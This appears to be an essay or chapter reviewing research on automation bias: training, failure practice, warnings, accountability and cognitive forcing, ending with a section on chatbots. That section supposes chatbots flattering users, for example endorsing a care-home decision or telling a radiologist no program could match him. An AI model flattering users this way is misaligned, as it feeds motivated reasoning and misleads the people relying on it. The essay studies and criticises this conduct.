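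It is also unclear whose blame she would escape. A judge can publicly point to a recommendation, but a woman who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice can hardly expect him to blame the chatbot. She could use the excuse mainly to avoid blaming herself. Some users did try this after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. The researchers' summary of these cases includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things", but also "I should have listened to my own intuition", from users who had left the wording to Claude and still blamed themselves.

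## Whether training, better machines or changed stakes correct the errors

A hospital whose doctors rely too much or too little on a diagnostic program could train them, buy a better program, or change what they gain and lose by using it. Training should be enough if the doctors are only badly informed, but not if private stakes or hidden motives cause their errors.

### Teaching people about automation bias

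Some of the earliest tests of training were experiments for NASA in the late 1990s, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and named the right button. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

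In the first experiment, with 80 students, those who had the aid missed on average 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted each one. They made these errors even though they underrated the aid. They thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were, so correcting their opinion would have made them trust it more.

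Students who made more of these errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions. This might reflect a wish to be rid of responsibility, but the students answered after the task and may just have been describing how they had worked.

In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including how to avoid the two kinds of error it causes, which are following wrong instructions and missing events the aid doesn't announce. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither kind of error became less common when students were told they must check, saw the word "Verify" or worked with a partner. Students who learned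 about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those told only that they could check, but the lesson made no difference to how many unannounced events they missed.

The lesson may have worked only for wrong instructions because each instruction serves as a reminder to check, whereas nothing on the screen marks an event the aid has overlooked. Students also learned from the lesson which mistakes the experimenter was looking for, and may have tried harder to avoid them because of this. If so, the lesson changed what they had at stake as well as what they knew.

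Professional pilots didn't benefit even this much. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave aircrews similar training and prompts, and neither had any effect. The crews' performance depended mostly on how well they flew a comparison leg and on how important each event was. Limited attention explains the effect of importance better than ignorance does, because a pilot who didn't know that automation can fail would have no reason to treat important events differently.

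The experiment also included a false warning of an engine fire, and some pilots later remembered other signs of a fire that hadn't been there. Training is unlikely to help a pilot who wrongly remembers checking, because he will think he already does what the training teaches.

### Practising with a machine that fails

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Practice may help more if the machine fails during it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its work by calling up tank levels, gas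 flows and other readings.

All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check it. In training, one group saw it handle ten faults correctly, while the other saw it miss two of ten. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. About 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The analysis included 23 students, so these percentages represent roughly eight people and two people, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

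The aid later missed another fault, and this time the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training.

The training did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of them had called up every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. Students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look for faults more often when the aid was silent.

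| Training | People | Problems the aid missed | Wrong advice from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to check, or "Verify" on the screen | Students | No effect | No effect |
| Lesson on automation bias | Students | No effect | Followed less often |
| Lesson and on-screen prompts | Professional aircrews | No effect | No effect |
| Practice with missed faults | Engineering students | Far fewer overlooked at first | No effect |

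Practice with failures could work simply by giving people better information. Before the aid's first miss in the test, the students who had only heard a warning had seen it catch 19 faults out of 19, while those given practice with failures had seen it catch 17. A common rule for estimating a chance from a short record adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. By that rule, the first group should have expected the aid to miss the next fault about 5% of the time (1/21) and the second about 14% (3/21). The second group had more reason to keep looking, and called up about a third more readings when the aid reported no fault.

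But the rule doesn't explain how quickly the first group improved. One failure should have raised their estimate only to about 8% (2/24) by the time of the second miss, yet the share who overlooked the fault fell from 80% to 22%. They seem to have reacted more out of alarm than because they had revised their estimate. That alarm might fade after months of faultless service, but a 100-minute test can't show whether it does.

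### Telling people what a machine can't do

Most people who use AI never get this kind of training. They are more likely to read a note about the system's limits, and two 2026 papers suggest that such notes have little effect.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions about whether skin marks were cancerous. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Everyone then judged 15 predictions, and those who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a bonus.

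Good and bad examples made little difference. Learning how sensitive the AI was to small changes did affect how people rated individual predictions. But when the researchers used six standards to measure how closely the ratings matched the AI's real performance, this group differed from the least informed one on only three standards for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Its general trust in the system was no different once the researchers allowed for differences that existed beforehand.

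The set of predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while what they had been told explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But part of the 31% arises simply because the AI did better on some sets than on others. A person who gave every prediction a rating of 70 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another, even if they noticed no difference in the AI's performance. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

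Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, but they had little chance to learn because they didn't know which predictions were right. They also had nothing to gain or lose by relying on the AI, and the experiment measured what they thought of it rather than whether they would use it.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compared a running estimate of the user's trust with a score for its own trustworthiness. When trust seemed too high during a conversation, the chatbot displayed a warning to verify the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. On 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning appeared alone, the estimate of the user's trust didn't change.

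Sometimes the system also prompted the chatbot to explain or correct its answer. The user's trust then rose on 14 of 21 occasions, fell on five and stayed the same on two. On some of the 21 occasions, trust hadn't been too high beforehand. An explanation meant to make users more careful can instead make the chatbot seem more impressive.

The study had no comparison group, and the estimate of trust depended mostly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's answers. The warning would therefore have seemed to fail even if a user read it, checked the answer and then accepted the answer. The trustworthiness score also fell as soon as a hidden observer planted a flaw, before the user had seen the flawed answer, so some of the excessive trust lasted only until the user read that answer.

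Correcting the chatbot's answer was the most dependable way to close the gap, and it worked in all six cases where trust had been too high. The correction made the answer more worthy of trust, so users didn't need to become more cautious. However, the system's design partly produced this result, because the system raised the chatbot's score with every correction.

### Better machines and better explanations

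Improving a machine should end misuse once the machine outperforms the user. It should also end disuse once the machine meets the user's standard, provided that standard doesn't keep rising as the machine improves. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on matching trust to a machine's abilities in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. People generally trusted reliable machines more than unreliable ones, but some studies found that they still trusted poor machines too much and good ones too little.

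People may also be slow to recognise an improvement. In one study in the review, when a machine improved, people's ratings of it rose by less than its reliability did. They also rated a machine that had fallen from perfect to 80% reliability below one that had been at 80% all along. After a hospital upgrades its diagnostic program, staff may therefore go on judging it by the old version, even if they have no wish to see it fail.

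Explanations of how a machine reached its answer had mixed results. Visual explanations helped in one study, explanations of single predictions made no difference in another, and explanations helped only when the system was unreliable in a third. Displaying uncertainty sometimes improved calibration but could add to the user's workload. Showing a cue only when a person was relying on the machine too much or too little was among the more promising methods, and it worked better than displaying the machine's reliability all the time. The information view can explain this, because a person with limited attention soon stops noticing a number that is always on the screen.

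We can learn little about motives from this research. The measures that Wischnewski and colleagues describe are mainly trust questionnaires, people's behaviour and physical signals such as brain activity. They don't include the score a user would require of a machine, or what the user would gain or lose by relying on it. One study found that people with high expectations of machines responded more to changes in reliability, but expecting a machine to perform well is different from requiring it to.

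Eighteen of the papers compared how much people relied on a machine with how much they should have. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that some participants may have relied on it only to reduce their workload. The studies therefore can't separate too much trust from a wish for less work. All of them took place online or in a laboratory, and few recruited experts, so the participants' jobs were rarely if ever at stake.

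Measuring trust separately from reliance sometimes reveals a gap between them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Bauhs and Cooke (1994) in which information about an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This resembles Ana, who knows that her aid is good and refuses it anyway. But in a later study of an aid for identifying combat targets, people who knew its reliability relied on it more than people who didn't, so information can change reliance too.

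Asking people to judge their own calibration isn't a good substitute. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who thought their trust matched an AI's performance also reported relying on it more. Someone who badly overrates a chatbot would give the same answers as someone who judges it correctly, and Rehman says the survey can't distinguish between them.

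Researchers could fill much of the gap by asking users what score they think the machine achieves and what score they require of it, both before and after any attempt to improve calibration. A study that measured only trust would miss a change in the score users require.

### What a failed course can show

People who keep making the same errors after training don't necessarily want to make them. Habit can also survive training, so an inspector who has pressed "approve" thousands of times may press it again before he remembers what he learned. So can inattention, because a pilot who knows that automation misses things still can't watch every display. A course may also teach the wrong thing, as when practice with missed faults left Bahner and colleagues' students just as ready to accept a false diagnosis.

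Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a motive explains her staff's errors and a 70% chance that habit or inattention does. She expects a course to fail 90% of the time against a motive, and 60% of the time against the other causes. If it fails, the chance that a motive is responsible becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

She has learned something, but habit or inattention is still the more likely explanation. The failure would be strong evidence of a motive only if training nearly always corrected errors that had other causes, and the experiments with students and pilots suggest that it doesn't.

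She would learn more by giving the same course to staff whose jobs are safe and staff whose jobs are at risk. Habit and inattention should affect both groups. Suppose she expects a 50% chance that the course will work only on the safe group if a motive is responsible, and a 10% chance otherwise. If it does work only on that group, her estimate of the chance that a motive is responsible should rise from 30% to 68%. She still wouldn't know whether the threatened staff had talked themselves into doubting the machine or were knowingly protecting their jobs.

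The same caution applies when information changes people's beliefs but not their behaviour, as it did with the Danish workers and ChatGPT.

### Making people answer for the result

Accountability is meant to change what users stand to lose. In the rule for a clear-headed user, its effect depends on which errors she must answer for. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own, and relying on the machine saves her effort worth 5. As before, *B* is her loss from her own errors and *C* is her loss from the machine's.

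| What she must answer for | *B* | *C* | Her criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Every wrong decision | 500 | 500 | 0.79 |
| Only wrong decisions made with the machine | 100 | 500 | 0.95 |

If she must answer for every error, the effort she saves matters less, and her criterion moves close to the task-best level of 0.80. If she must answer only for errors she makes by trusting the machine, she will refuse machines that are much better than she is. A hospital that investigates every error a doctor makes with a program, but not the errors she makes alone, would therefore encourage disuse.

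The evidence on accountability is mixed. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) proposed accountability as a remedy and tested it on two groups. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance, but adds that there has been surprisingly little research on it in work with machines.

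The effect seems harder to produce in professionals. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable during simulated flights, but this didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better than the others, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case the feeling didn't make them careful. Pilots also already answer for their decisions at work, so an experiment may add little accountability.

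Where accountability reduces errors, it may do so because people who expect to justify their decisions pay more attention, so the improvement doesn't show that the original errors came from a wish to avoid responsibility. Being observed can also make reliance worse, as it did for the freelancers in Almog's study.

### Keeping people in the decision

Some remedies leave the user part of the work, such as letting her adjust an algorithm's forecasts. This made participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues more willing to use the algorithm. Employers could reduce disuse this way with little loss of accuracy if they allowed only small adjustments. A person who could change the forecasts freely might lose most of the algorithm's benefit by overruling it whenever it was right and she was wrong.

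Cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Ventura and colleagues report that it reduces the opposite error, overreliance, even when the machine's answers come with explanations. It may work by making people think. It also changes their stakes, because a user who has to do the work anyway saves no effort by accepting the machine's answer. In the example above, *E* falls from 5 to 0, and her criterion rises from 0.75 back to 0.80.

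Cognitive forcing could also cause disuse. Almog's freelancers had to choose their own answer first, and on average they accepted the AI's answer too rarely, even when nobody could see them switch. People may become attached to an answer once they commit to it. The method therefore suits tasks where people accept too much advice, and could do harm where they already reject good advice.

Neither method removes the threat of losing a job. A bonus helped in Sialkot, where no jobs were at risk, but workers who expect a machine to replace them would probably also need a credible promise that they can stay. Suppose a worker who scores 80 loses the equivalent of 10 points by showing that a machine can do her job, so she requires it to score 90. If her employer guarantees her job but she sees a 30% chance that he will break his word, her expected loss falls to 3 points and the score she requires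 falls to 83. She would then accept a machine that scores 85, which she would have refused without the guarantee.

Employers could also involve workers in testing the machine. Workers know which cases are difficult, so they might design a better test than a manager would, though those who want the machine to fail might fill it with rare cases. To guard against this, both sides could agree on the cases and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. A worker who has agreed that a score of 90 is good enough will find it harder to decide later that the machine needs 95, or that accuracy was never what mattered. She may still refuse to use the machine, but her employer will know that its score isn't the reason.

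### What an AI assistant can do

Unlike a cutting die or an alarm, an AI assistant can discuss a decision with the person who is trying to hand it over. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home, and it tells her that she is a devoted daughter and that the home is clearly the right choice. She might be relieved, partly because she no longer has to decide.

Flattery of this kind makes motivated reasoning easier. People normally need some effort to build a convincing case for the conclusion they want, and they sometimes fail. A chatbot can write one in seconds, and it seems neutral. If a radiologist who fears for his job asks whether a diagnostic program is really ready, a chatbot could reply that no program could match his experience. That would encourage disuse, just as the chatbot's flattery encouraged misuse in the daughter.

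A more useful reply would separate the facts from the value judgement. The chatbot could explain what care her father is likely to need, what each option would cost, and which warning signs mean he is no longer safe alone. It can't settle how much of her career she ought to give up for him, so it could say so and ask what matters most to her. She would then have to make that part of the decision herself, but would still get help with the rest. Refusing to give any opinion would be a mistake, because a person who describes violence at home and asks whether it is normal needs a clear answer.

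The chatbot can also state its limits, but the experiments on warnings suggest that it should be specific. A line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes resembles the warning that mostly failed to change trust in Ding and colleagues' study. If the chatbot tells the daughter that it has heard only her account and doesn't know what her father wants, she learns which part of its answer to doubt and whom to ask. Someone with the opposite motive could misuse even a specific warning. The radiologist could cite a program's accurate warning that it does poorly on rare diseases as a reason not to use it for common ones.

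Developers may find it hard to encourage such conduct if they judge replies by how much users like them. Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to like conversations in which they hand over value judgements. Ratings given straight after a reply would therefore tend to favour replies that give a verdict, because any regret comes later. Developers could ask some users to rate the reply again after a few weeks, when those users know how the decision turned out.

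A randomised experiment could test whether it helps when a chatbot hands a decision back to the user. People with a real decision to make would get either a verdict, a verdict with its specific limits, or the relevant facts and a question about their own priorities. The researchers would record what each person decided, whom they held responsible for the decision and whether they regretted it a month later. They would also need to count how many people in the third group asked another chatbot for a verdict, since handing back a decision achieves little if the user can quickly get a verdict elsewhere.
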